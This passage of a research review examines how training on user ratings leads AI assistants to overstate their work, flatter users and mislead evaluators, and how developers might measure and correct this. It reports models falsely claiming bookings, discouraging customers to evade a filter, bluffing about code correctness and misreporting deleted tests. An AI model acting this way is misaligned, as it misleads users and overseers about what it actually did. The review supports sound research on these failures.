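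Williams and colleagues then used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped falsely claiming success but learned to talk people out of booking instead, by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Discouraging a customer doesn't require a false statement, so the filter was more likely to miss it. Similarly, a developer who trained an assistant not to write "it matches your bank statement" without checking could end up with one that doesn't mention the bank statement in its report.

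A model can also learn to treat some users differently from others. In a separate set of conversations about personal problems, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to users with that group's traits and behaved well with everyone else. If the same happened with claims about finished work, an assistant might overclaim mainly to users who seem unlikely to check, and the average across all users would hardly show it.

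The users were simulated, and they may rate bad news more harshly than real people do. The reward in these conversations also came only from their feedback, not from whether a booking existed. Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour emerge in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't peculiar to one model. It is unknown how quickly it would appear with real customers, whose reactions are mixed.

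### What happens to the model's beliefs?

A model that makes more false claims after training may have become worse at identifying the facts, or it may have stopped reporting them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations with a simulated shop. A customer asks for a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has the product data, in which the cheapest item has the feature, lacks it, or has no entry for it. The table shows how often a Llama 3 model told the customer that this item had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate satisfaction.

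| What the product data showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so the data supported 73% of "yes" answers before training and only 39% afterwards. The share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

Liang and colleagues also had the model answer multiple-choice questions about the products, and used the probability it gave each option to estimate what it "believes". These probabilities changed little, while the model's claims to customers increasingly diverged from them. This supports the view that training changed what the model reports more than what it can work out. The model may therefore still contain the information a customer needs.

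Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language harmed the people who relied on it. After training, paltering did the most harm, more than false claims. Paltering means saying true things that mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Its estimated harm nearly doubled after training.

The largest changes appeared in the shop, where a customer's satisfaction could be entirely independent of whether the product was right. The four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues tracked rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. An AI judge also did most of the classifying. It agreed with people when they agreed strongly among themselves, but people often disagreed about what counts as misleading.

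### Misleading human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that this kind of training affects how well real people judge a model's work. The models either answered questions about long passages, arguing for one of two options, or wrote short programs. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from choices on Arena. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

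| | Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | Questions, reward from Arena choices | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

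The outputs were hardly more correct after training than before. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are only two options. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they weren't simply taking less care.

The trained models invented statistics that evaluators found convincing, quoted the passage selectively, and no longer contradicted themselves partway through an argument. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the simple tests people wrote. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the same models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in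 general.

However, the set-up may have rewarded persuasion unusually strongly. Wen and colleagues list the question, the options and the model's argument as training inputs for the reward model, but not the passage. If the reward model had no access to the passage, it could score little except how plausible an argument sounded, and a better-informed reward model might have given more credit for correct answers. Evaluators also had very little time, with three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. The programming reward was based on passing the two easiest tests, not on ratings. Wen and colleagues chose those tests because their evaluators also tended to write simple ones.

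The evaluators judged whether outputs were correct, not how satisfied they were. They were misled mostly by the arguments and programs themselves, and little by self-presentation such as "I have tested this thoroughly". The experiment therefore shows that training on flawed judgements can make work look better than it is, but it doesn't measure how much a model's remarks about itself contribute. Such remarks plausibly do contribute, since Hosking and colleagues found that annotators miss more errors in assertive text.

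### What limits the effect

Ratings have less influence where a program can check the result. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct pushes a model towards neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, because the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward (c is zero in the notation above). But such a reward won't remove boasting that a model picked up at another stage of training, since honest wording doesn't increase the reward either.

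Developers can instead reward stated confidence directly, so that high confidence raises the reward when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong. The same paper analyses a formula that gives a model the highest average reward for stating its true chance of being right, but penalises overstatement less than understatement. With one setting of the formula (k = 10), a model with a 50% chance of being right loses about 1.6 times as much by saying 30% as by saying 70%, so a model unsure of its own accuracy would do better to guess high.

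Sometimes a program can check the work but not the claim about it. Tests can show that code is faulty, but no number of tests proves that it is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge code under a reward with this gap. Answering "correct" always earned an amount b. Answering "buggy" earned r, but only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. On a faulty program, "correct" was therefore a bluff that always paid. If a model's attempts to expose a bug succeed with probability p, the honest answer pays more on average when

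p × r > b

The models started with a p of about 0.7, so exposing a bug had to earn at least 1.4 times as much reward as the bluff. In tests with code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, honest answering never collapsed when the reward met this condition. When it didn't, most runs drifted into bluffing. A few runs just below the threshold recovered because honest attempts became more successful with practice before bluffing replaced them.

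Raising the reward for honesty indefinitely doesn't work either. When exposing a bug earned three times the average reward of bluffing, the models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy. As in the simulated shop, training seems to have changed the models' stated answers more than the answers they computed internally. In some of the logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still recover the right answer from the internal activity of a model that had learned to bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unchecked claims, so their results show the effects of such a reward, not how often developers use one.

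Most developers combine several rewards, which reduces the effect of each one. If ratings make up half of the total and no other reward favours confident wording, the bonus falls from 0.06 to 0.03, and the share of confident claims in the earlier example rises to 31% instead of 45%. The balance can be hard to get right, as OpenAI found when it added thumbs-up data to GPT-4o's training.

Disappointed users who come back don't necessarily correct the problem either, because their disappointment lowers the ratings of later answers, not of the one that misled them. A reward model that scores each answer separately cannot connect the two. Williams and colleagues tried training on feedback from longer conversations, of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show whether this would help or make things worse.

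Users may learn to discount what a model says about itself. Lang and colleagues note that if evaluators knew exactly how an agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, they would no longer misjudge it on average. Real users can only approximate this, and they would also discount true claims. Discounting may not stop the model from overclaiming either. Once nearly every answer says "definitely fixed", including the phrase gives an answer no advantage, but an answer without it may still lose comparisons.

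### Evidence from newer models

The experiments that trained models on ratings or simulated feedback used small open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The 2026 studies update parts of this evidence, but neither involves a leading commercial model. Fein and colleagues show that recent reward models still give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and Bottman and Oblomkov show that uncheckable claims remain a weak point in training on checkable tasks. The closest evidence on leading commercial models is OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models more often left obstacles out of their reports, but training on ratings may or may not be the cause.

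Greater ability could strengthen or weaken the effect. In Bottman and Oblomkov's condition, a model that succeeds more often has a higher p, so a smaller reward is enough to make honest work worthwhile, and bluffing becomes less attractive. An assistant that can nearly always repair the spreadsheet has little to gain by pretending it did. But people also give stronger models harder work, which makes evaluators rely more on the model's own account of that work.

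## How is this related to sycophancy?

Ratings that reward a model for overstating its own work can also reward it for flattering users. Sycophancy flatters the user or the user's views, while inflated self-presentation makes the system's work look better than it is. Suppose the photographer uploads the spreadsheet and writes, "I think the total is low because I forgot a receipt." An assistant that replies "Good thinking, that must be it" without checking is sycophantic. One that replies "I have tested every formula" without testing any is overclaiming. Either reply might raise the rating without correcting the total, and the developer would see the same thumbs-up for both.

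### Praise for the user and praise for the work

A single sentence can flatter both the user and the assistant. "You're right, that is definitely the cause" endorses the user's guess and presents the assistant's judgement as reliable, so a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the agreement or the certainty. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) includes "certainty matching" in its list of ways a model can wrongly endorse what a user says. A reply can also praise the question and then the answer, as in "That's a sharp question, and here is a complete solution." Both compliments depend on the assistant's judgement, so a user who accepts the first has some reason to accept the second.

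Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured excessive praise of users by comparing what a model gave with what the occasion warranted:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

How much praise is warranted depends on how good the user's contribution is and how well someone like them would usually do. "Great work!" may suit a five-year-old who adds two numbers, but not an engineer. By this standard, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1% of GPT-5.4's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The standard is partly a matter of taste, and two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with the researchers about which praise was excessive. But differences in taste can't explain the large gaps between tasks, such as Claude's rates of 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. Excessive praise was much more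 common where the quality of an answer is hard to check, which is also where a system's claims about itself seem to have the most influence.

Users may accept an AI's praise of them more readily than its praise of itself. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which praise from computers affected people's evaluations even when they recognised it as insincere. In the experiment in *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, people treated a computer's praise of another as more valid and friendlier than its praise of itself. Nass and colleagues (1994), in *Machines, Social Attributions, and Ethopoeia*, also studied how people assess computers after self-evaluations and evaluations by others, and concluded that people apply social rules to machines inappropriately. *Self-promotion or bragging* reports a similar reaction to human self-promoters, whom people like less and don't see as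 more competent.

Training on ratings might therefore reward an AI more for flattering the user than for praising itself. But the early experiments used computers far simpler than today's assistants, and people can discount a system's self-praise without rating the system lower than if it hadn't praised itself.

### Giving way and apologising

When a user objects to an answer, agreeing with them conflicts with appearing competent. If the photographer replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistant has to withdraw its stated confidence to agree. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues put this challenge to five assistants after they had answered questions on mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes replaced correct answers with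 wrong ones, even when they had reported high confidence in a separate exchange. Those models are long out of date, but in Naveed and Fain's 2026 experiment, a model still did much worse under repeated pushback unless it was instructed to put accuracy before agreement.

An admission that a model makes almost every time tells the user almost nothing. Hearing it multiplies the odds that the answer was wrong by

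P(admission if the answer is wrong) / P(admission if the answer is right)

If the denominator is 0.98, this factor can't exceed 1.02. In the photographer's case, giving way would happen to be correct because the total is wrong, but the assistant could give way without finding row 47.

A model can also please users by talking itself down. An assistant that says "You know these accounts far better than I do, so I may have missed something" compliments the photographer and lowers expectations of itself. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy, included hedging among the nine possible facets it started from. Self-criticism may earn some goodwill, since people in the early computer experiment also found a computer's criticism of itself friendlier than its criticism of another. But "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the medical search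 engine in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and Crolic and colleagues' warning not to expect much from a chatbot didn't raise the company's ratings overall.

An apology for a real mistake tells users something they need to know, and it may also improve their opinion of the system. An earlier experiment found that people trusted a chatbot more when it corrected its own error than when another source did. A model trained on ratings could learn to apologise just to gain approval, even for mistakes it hadn't made. Approval gained from a needless apology would contaminate the ratings, as would approval gained from a false claim of success.

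### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day.

OpenAI thinks user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, but doesn't present it as the only cause. Besides the reward signal from thumbs data, the update included changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, likely amplifying the shift we saw". OpenAI's shorter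 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts more weight on feedback. It says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included user thumbs ratings, which training had already rewarded. If users press thumbs-up for agreeable answers, that preference raises both the model's reward in training and its result in the test, so the test result does little to confirm the reward. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test specifically for sycophancy, so the expert testers' unease was the main warning.

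The case shows that user approval can mislead a developer. It doesn't show an effect of self-presentation, because OpenAI describes no change in how the model talked about its own competence or work. OpenAI also doesn't report a comparison that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal from that of the other changes.

### How people rate sycophantic answers

Sharma and colleagues provided early evidence that people favour answers that agree with them. They analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose the answer they preferred from each pair. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer was chosen, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

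In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined that dataset again, along with two others. They used a language model to judge whether the user's statement was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the winning answer agreed more with the user than the losing answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

| Who made the choices | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
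|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right, which is reasonable. The large exception is Arena, where voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. A model rewarded for agreeing with correct users may still learn to agree with users in general. Similarly, raters with good reason to prefer confident answers can still teach a model to sound sure when it is wrong.

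In another test, Sharma and colleagues wrote messages in which a user stated a misconception, and compared replies that agreed with replies that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply beat it 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred some of the sycophantic replies, but these were written to someone else, so they didn't flatter the crowdworkers unless they shared the misconception. The crowdworkers were probably responding to how convincing the replies were, since the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. This evidence is therefore about persuasive wording at least as much as flattery.

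Later experiments tested how people rate an AI that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. Those who talked to the approving version rated its responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The paper as published in *Science* (2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people, in which quality ratings were 9% to 15% higher for sycophantic replies.

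People also scored the approving version about 8% higher on a measure of how capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous it was, although its instructions covered only how it should view their behaviour. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". A model may therefore seem more competent because it praises the user, even if it makes no claims about itself.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so the difference could come from people liking agreement or disliking criticism. Comparing emphatic answers with hedged ones leaves the same ambiguity, because people may be rewarding emphasis or penalizing doubt.

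In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most want to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer who treated these choices as votes for the best advice would therefore misinterpret them.

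### Does the preference last?

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations about personal matters with one of the three kinds of assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did. People felt increasingly understood by the assistant over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. Other reactions to each conversation, such as mood and certainty, stayed level or fell slightly. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), a difference that a rating of the assistant wouldn't measure.

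Whether sycophancy makes people rely on an assistant more and more is less clear. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) uses data from a three-week sycophancy study to examine how often people asked the AI subjective personal questions. Such use rose significantly in the sycophantic group and not in the balanced group, but the two groups' trends did not differ significantly from each other, so the result doesn't establish that sycophancy caused the rise. Using an AI may be enough on its own to change people's preferences. In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts.

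Sycophancy may also increase as an assistant learns about its user. The assistants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study kept no memory between conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Users' steady approval of a flattering assistant over three weeks doesn't show that users would keep approving of one that boasts about its work, because boasts can be easier to disprove. A photographer who is told that a file contains no errors can find one, whereas someone who is told they were right in an argument with a friend may never see clear evidence against it.

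### One problem or two?

Sharma and colleagues use "sycophancy" for any case in which a model "seeks human approval in unwanted ways". On that definition, "I have tested this thoroughly" is sycophantic if the model learned to write it because users liked it. The broad definition is useful because it groups behaviours that share a cause. If a developer penalises only flattery, the model may win approval some other way. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant made a similar switch when it stopped inventing bookings and began talking customers out of booking.

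Most other definitions require the model to favour the user. The dictionary entries in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* describe flattering other people, often for one's own advantage. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) defines AI sycophancy by its aim of pleasing or affirming the user, whether or not it is accurate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) applies the label only when a model's agreement or support damages its accuracy, independence or completeness. If a model makes the same boast in the same words to every user, it isn't affirming any of them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the historical idea of sycophancy also assumes a human motive, so the ordinary meaning of the word can't settle how to classify a model's behaviour.

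The way researchers test for sycophancy gives a stronger reason to treat inflated self-presentation separately. One of Sharma and colleagues' tests asks for feedback on a text and calculates

sycophancy = positivity when the user likes the text − positivity when the user dislikes it

A boast that appears in every reply cancels out because it is the same in both terms. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' method requires a claim by the user to grade, and "Please fix the total" contains none. Vennemeyer and colleagues count only praise of the user. An assistant could therefore score perfectly on all three tests and still write "it matches your bank statement" without having opened the statement. A test for that kind of overclaim has to compare the assistant's report with the work it did, regardless of what the user believes.

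The two problems may also need different remedies. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that a single sycophancy score can hide different failures that don't respond to the same fix, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreeing with users and praising them as separable behaviours. Neither paper establishes whether boasting is also separable, but a remedy for one problem could plausibly worsen the other. For example, training an assistant to hold its position under pushback would protect correct answers, but might also lead it to defend the faulty spreadsheet when the photographer rightly objects.

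## How can the effect be measured and removed?

Comparing an assistant's report with its work can expose an overclaim, but it can't show how much the overclaim raised the rating. To measure that, a researcher has to change the report while keeping the work the same.

### An experiment that isolates the words

The researcher starts with a set of answers, some correct and some with known faults. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, built a set of deliberately flawed answers to study how people and models compare outputs. A researcher could do the same with repaired spreadsheets, leaving a faulty entry like the one in row 47 in half of them. The researcher then writes a plain, a hedged and an emphatic note for each file, and randomly assigns which note each participant sees.

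Telling a model to sound confident is a weaker method, because the instruction can change the answer as well as the tone. Hosking and colleagues' instruction to be cautious, for instance, also led to many more refusals. Editing finished answers avoids most of this problem if someone checks the edits. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses this method to study receptiveness to the other person's view rather than confidence. The researchers rewrote people's replies to be more receptive while keeping the original verdict and reasons, checked that the conclusions hadn't changed, and compared ratings of the two versions.

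Each participant should see only one note, since people who see several can guess what the experiment tests. The product's name and appearance should also be the same for everyone. Villa, Welsch and Denisova (2024), in *Evaluating Interactive AI*, warn that people's expectations of new technology can act as a placebo and distort user studies.

The researcher also needs to vary whether people can check the file, for example by giving half of them the correct total. For each kind of file and user, the effect of the claim is the average rating with the claim minus the average rating with the plain note. The table shows invented results for the claim "I have tested this thoroughly", in points on a five-point scale.

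| | Correct file | Faulty file |
|---|---|---|
| User can't check | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| User can check | +0.1 | −0.4 |

The claim adds 0.3 points to the ratings of faulty files when the user can't check them, which is where a false assurance does most harm. If the four groups are equally large, the average effect is less than 0.1, so a developer who looked only at the average might decide that the claim hardly matters.

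### How many people does it take?

For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the difference to detect. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected five-point satisfaction ratings with standard deviations of 0.94 and 1.05, so 1 is a reasonable guess for σ. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points then takes about 392 people per group, or 784 in total. A difference of 0.1 takes four times as many.

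Testing whether the effect depends on the user's ability to check the AI's answers requires more participants, because the researcher is comparing two differences, each with its own error. If the effect is 0.2 points larger among people who can't check, detecting that takes four groups of about 784 people, or more than 3,000 in total. Many of the experiments on AI descriptions and stated confidence had fewer than 100 people per group.

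A developer has far more users than a laboratory has participants, but few of them rate anything. At the 0.6% rate reported for Cider Chat, collecting 392 ratings for each version would take about 65,000 conversation turns per version. The claim might also change which users leave a rating, so a fair comparison counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down as shares of everyone who received each version, not only of those who rated it.

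A live test shouldn't give real users false assurances, so the developer can let the assistant write its usual reports and then delete the assurances from a random half of them.

### Why ordinary ratings can't settle it

Developers already have millions of logged ratings, and it is tempting to compare those of confident and hedged answers. In the notation used for training, where a rating is the quality of the help (q) plus the effect of the words (c), that comparison gives

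difference in average ratings = difference in c + difference in average q

Suppose users rate correct answers 4.2 on average and wrong ones 3.2, whatever the wording. If 80% of confident answers and 50% of hedged ones are correct, the confident answers will average 4.0 and the hedged ones 3.7. The logged ratings will differ by 0.3 points even though the wording had no effect.

If an assistant sounds most confident about easy requests that users barely care about, its confident answers could instead get lower ratings on average, even though confidence raises the rating of any given answer. Collecting more data won't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the type of request, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the two combined.

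Arena now gives users of its agent service a randomly chosen model and estimates how much each model improves outcomes such as approvals, praise and complaints. Like an A/B test, this compares whole models, so it doesn't separate the effect of a model's wording from the effect of its work. The method can also randomise other parts of an agent, and Arena plans to extend it to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. Randomising an instruction about how to report on work would come closer to isolating the effect of wording, provided the instruction didn't also change the work.

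### Removing or matching the claims

The most direct remedy is to remove the self-presentation before collecting ratings. Another model can delete the assurances from the two answers a labeller will compare, or rewrite both with the same degree of confidence, so that the labeller can't prefer one for sounding surer.

Some evidence that matching works comes from AI judges, which tend to favour their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had one model rewrite both answers in the same style before the judges chose. Rewriting in an "attractive" style cut a measure of this self-preference from 18.7% to 7.2% for one Llama model and from 3.3% to 1.4% for a larger one. Some bias remained, perhaps because the judges also preferred the content of their own answers. Human labellers might respond differently.

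Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-motivated annotators, or carefully combining several people's judgements, but don't propose removing assertive language. Training could help annotators look past tone. Simply averaging more ratings would not help, because if annotators all overlook the same errors in assertive text, adding more of them reduces the margin of error without correcting the bias. They also found that Command 52B sounded less assertive than Llama 2 13B at the same level of rated quality, so a model doesn't have to sound sure to earn good ratings.

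Matching requires a way to tell when two answers are equally assertive. Ghafouri and colleagues trained a model for this on 800 texts that people had scored, including news comments, persuasive arguments and scientific writing. Its squared error was less than half that of the best earlier tool. However, the model measures how sure a text sounds, not whether it is true, so it can't detect a false claim such as "it matches your bank statement".

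The main objection is that removing confidence also removes information. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, wording is the main evidence users have of a model's certainty. A filter that removes every remark about the work would also remove an honest report's warning about the unopened bank statement, so that report would earn the same rating as one that hid the problem. Training would then give the assistant no reason to include the warning.

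This is a good argument against a crude filter, but not against rating the work separately. A developer can keep factual statements that match the log, such as that a file wouldn't open, and remove only unsupported assurances. Labellers then judge the work, and a separate score rewards the assistant for confidence that matches the truth. PPO-C similarly scores the answer without its confidence number. Users would still see the full report, since the filter applies only to what labellers and the reward model see.

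### Statistical control for style

Instead of changing the answers, a developer can try to subtract the effect of style from the results. Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, introduced this in August 2024, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain. The site normally uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a strength, β, for each model. Style control adds a term for the difference in style, z:

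P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

The calculation estimates γ, the weight of style, from all the votes at once. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the calculation attributes that advantage to γ and lowers the β of a model that writes long answers. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) therefore count as almost equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different.

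Li and colleagues controlled for length, headers, bold text and lists, and length mattered most. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In 2025, Arena added controls for emoji and emotional tone. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the correction, Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose.

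The method takes little compute and works on votes that a site already has. It can also help when testing reward models. *WorldPM* (2025) applied it to a family of preference models and found signs that those with more parameters and more training data depended less on style.

But style control still relies on logged comparisons, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with real quality. The user's request can also distort the analysis. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them. If a developer added an assertiveness score to the formula, γ would include any advantage that confident answers earned by being right more often, so the correction would penalise models that had good reason to be sure.

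The right correction also varies with the setting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site returned to uncorrected scores for search, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, Arena found and corrected two more biases in a new kind of vote, including one that favoured the answer on the left. A statistical correction can only remove biases that someone has thought to include. The features Arena describes for style and tone don't cover claims about finished work.

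### Changing how the system shows its verdict

A system can influence ratings less by changing how it displays its own estimate. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested seven ways to display predicted ratings for jokes. They raised some predictions by one star and lowered others by one star, creating a two-star gap. The table shows the resulting gap in users' own ratings, after adjusting for the unaltered predictions.

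| Display | Gap in users' ratings, in stars |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary (two options) | 0.45 |

Showing the estimate as a graphic instead of a number reduced the bias by more than a third. Making the estimate vaguer had no detectable effect, so an assistant that said "roughly 90%" instead of "92%" might influence ratings just as much.

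In a second study, which also varied how people gave their ratings, showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number made no clear difference. The gap averaged about 0.75 stars when the prediction and the rating were both numbers or both graphics, and about 0.52 when the formats differed. A developer who shows confidence as a percentage might therefore do better to ask for ratings in another form.

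This remedy takes little work and still gives the user the information. It is harder to apply to prose, because a developer can turn "92%" into a coloured bar but can't easily do the same with "I have tested this thoroughly". Much of the bias also remains. Showing the confidence only after the user has rated the answer would stop it from influencing that rating, but that would be too late to help the user decide what to check.

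### Rating after the outcome is known

A photographer who rates a repaired file immediately is partly predicting how the tax return will turn out, and the assistant's words can change that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang and colleagues) proposes letting people see the outcome before they rate. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the training method simulates them. A simulated customer talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy, then gives feedback after a language model has determined whether the product meets the customer's needs. The assistant's claims can still affect what the customer buys, but not whether the product has the promised feature.

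Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a Llama 3 model on 200 people. They had trained one on immediate feedback and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Participants shopped for a product with a required feature and rated the assistant. Those who bought something then learned whether it had the feature, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
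|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two models hardly differ, so an A/B test based on them would have given no reason to prefer the model trained on simulated outcomes. Those ratings were related to how much people benefited from that model, but had no detectable relation to benefit for the model trained on immediate feedback. Training on simulated outcomes in the shop also improved results on unrelated tests. It raised a score for avoiding made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback left the score at 0.43.

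The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 probably reflects anger at being misled as well as the poor purchase, so a later rating isn't a pure measure of quality. This may be an advantage for training, because the rating penalises the false promise along with the bad result. A more serious gap is that people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so later ratings might not correct an assistant that talked customers out of good purchases, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to do.

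The simulation also has to include the facts that matter. The shop had a complete list of each product's features. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no incentive to exaggerate, because the simulation's errors don't depend on what the assistant says. But a simulation that lacks the information about row 47 will show that the tax return went well. Real outcomes would reveal the fault, though perhaps months later and only to some users.

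### Checking the work

When a program or an expert can test a result, developers can use the test instead of an opinion. A correct total, for example, then counts as correct however the assistant describes it. AI judges' opinions can also be a poor substitute for testing. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that these judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of whether models behave as intended.

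A check can also compare the agent's report with a record of its work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert.

Automated checks also need to be tested for errors. One of Arena's measures for agents counts failed commands, and until October 2026 it used simple rules to find them. According to the site's changelog, those rules sometimes treated correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed real errors that a chain of commands had hidden. A language model now makes these judgements, which brings back the risk that an evaluator will misread the evidence. Some outputs, such as a birthday message, have no result to test, so a developer has to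 rely on what people think of them.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the actual result into a reward. Some obvious rules reward exaggeration. Suppose an assistant earns its stated confidence when it is right and loses the same amount when it is wrong. If it has a 70% chance of being right, it earns 0.28 on average by saying 70% and 0.40 by saying 100%.

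A proper scoring rule gives the highest average reward for stating the true probability. The best known is the quadratic or Brier rule:

reward = 1 − (p − x)²

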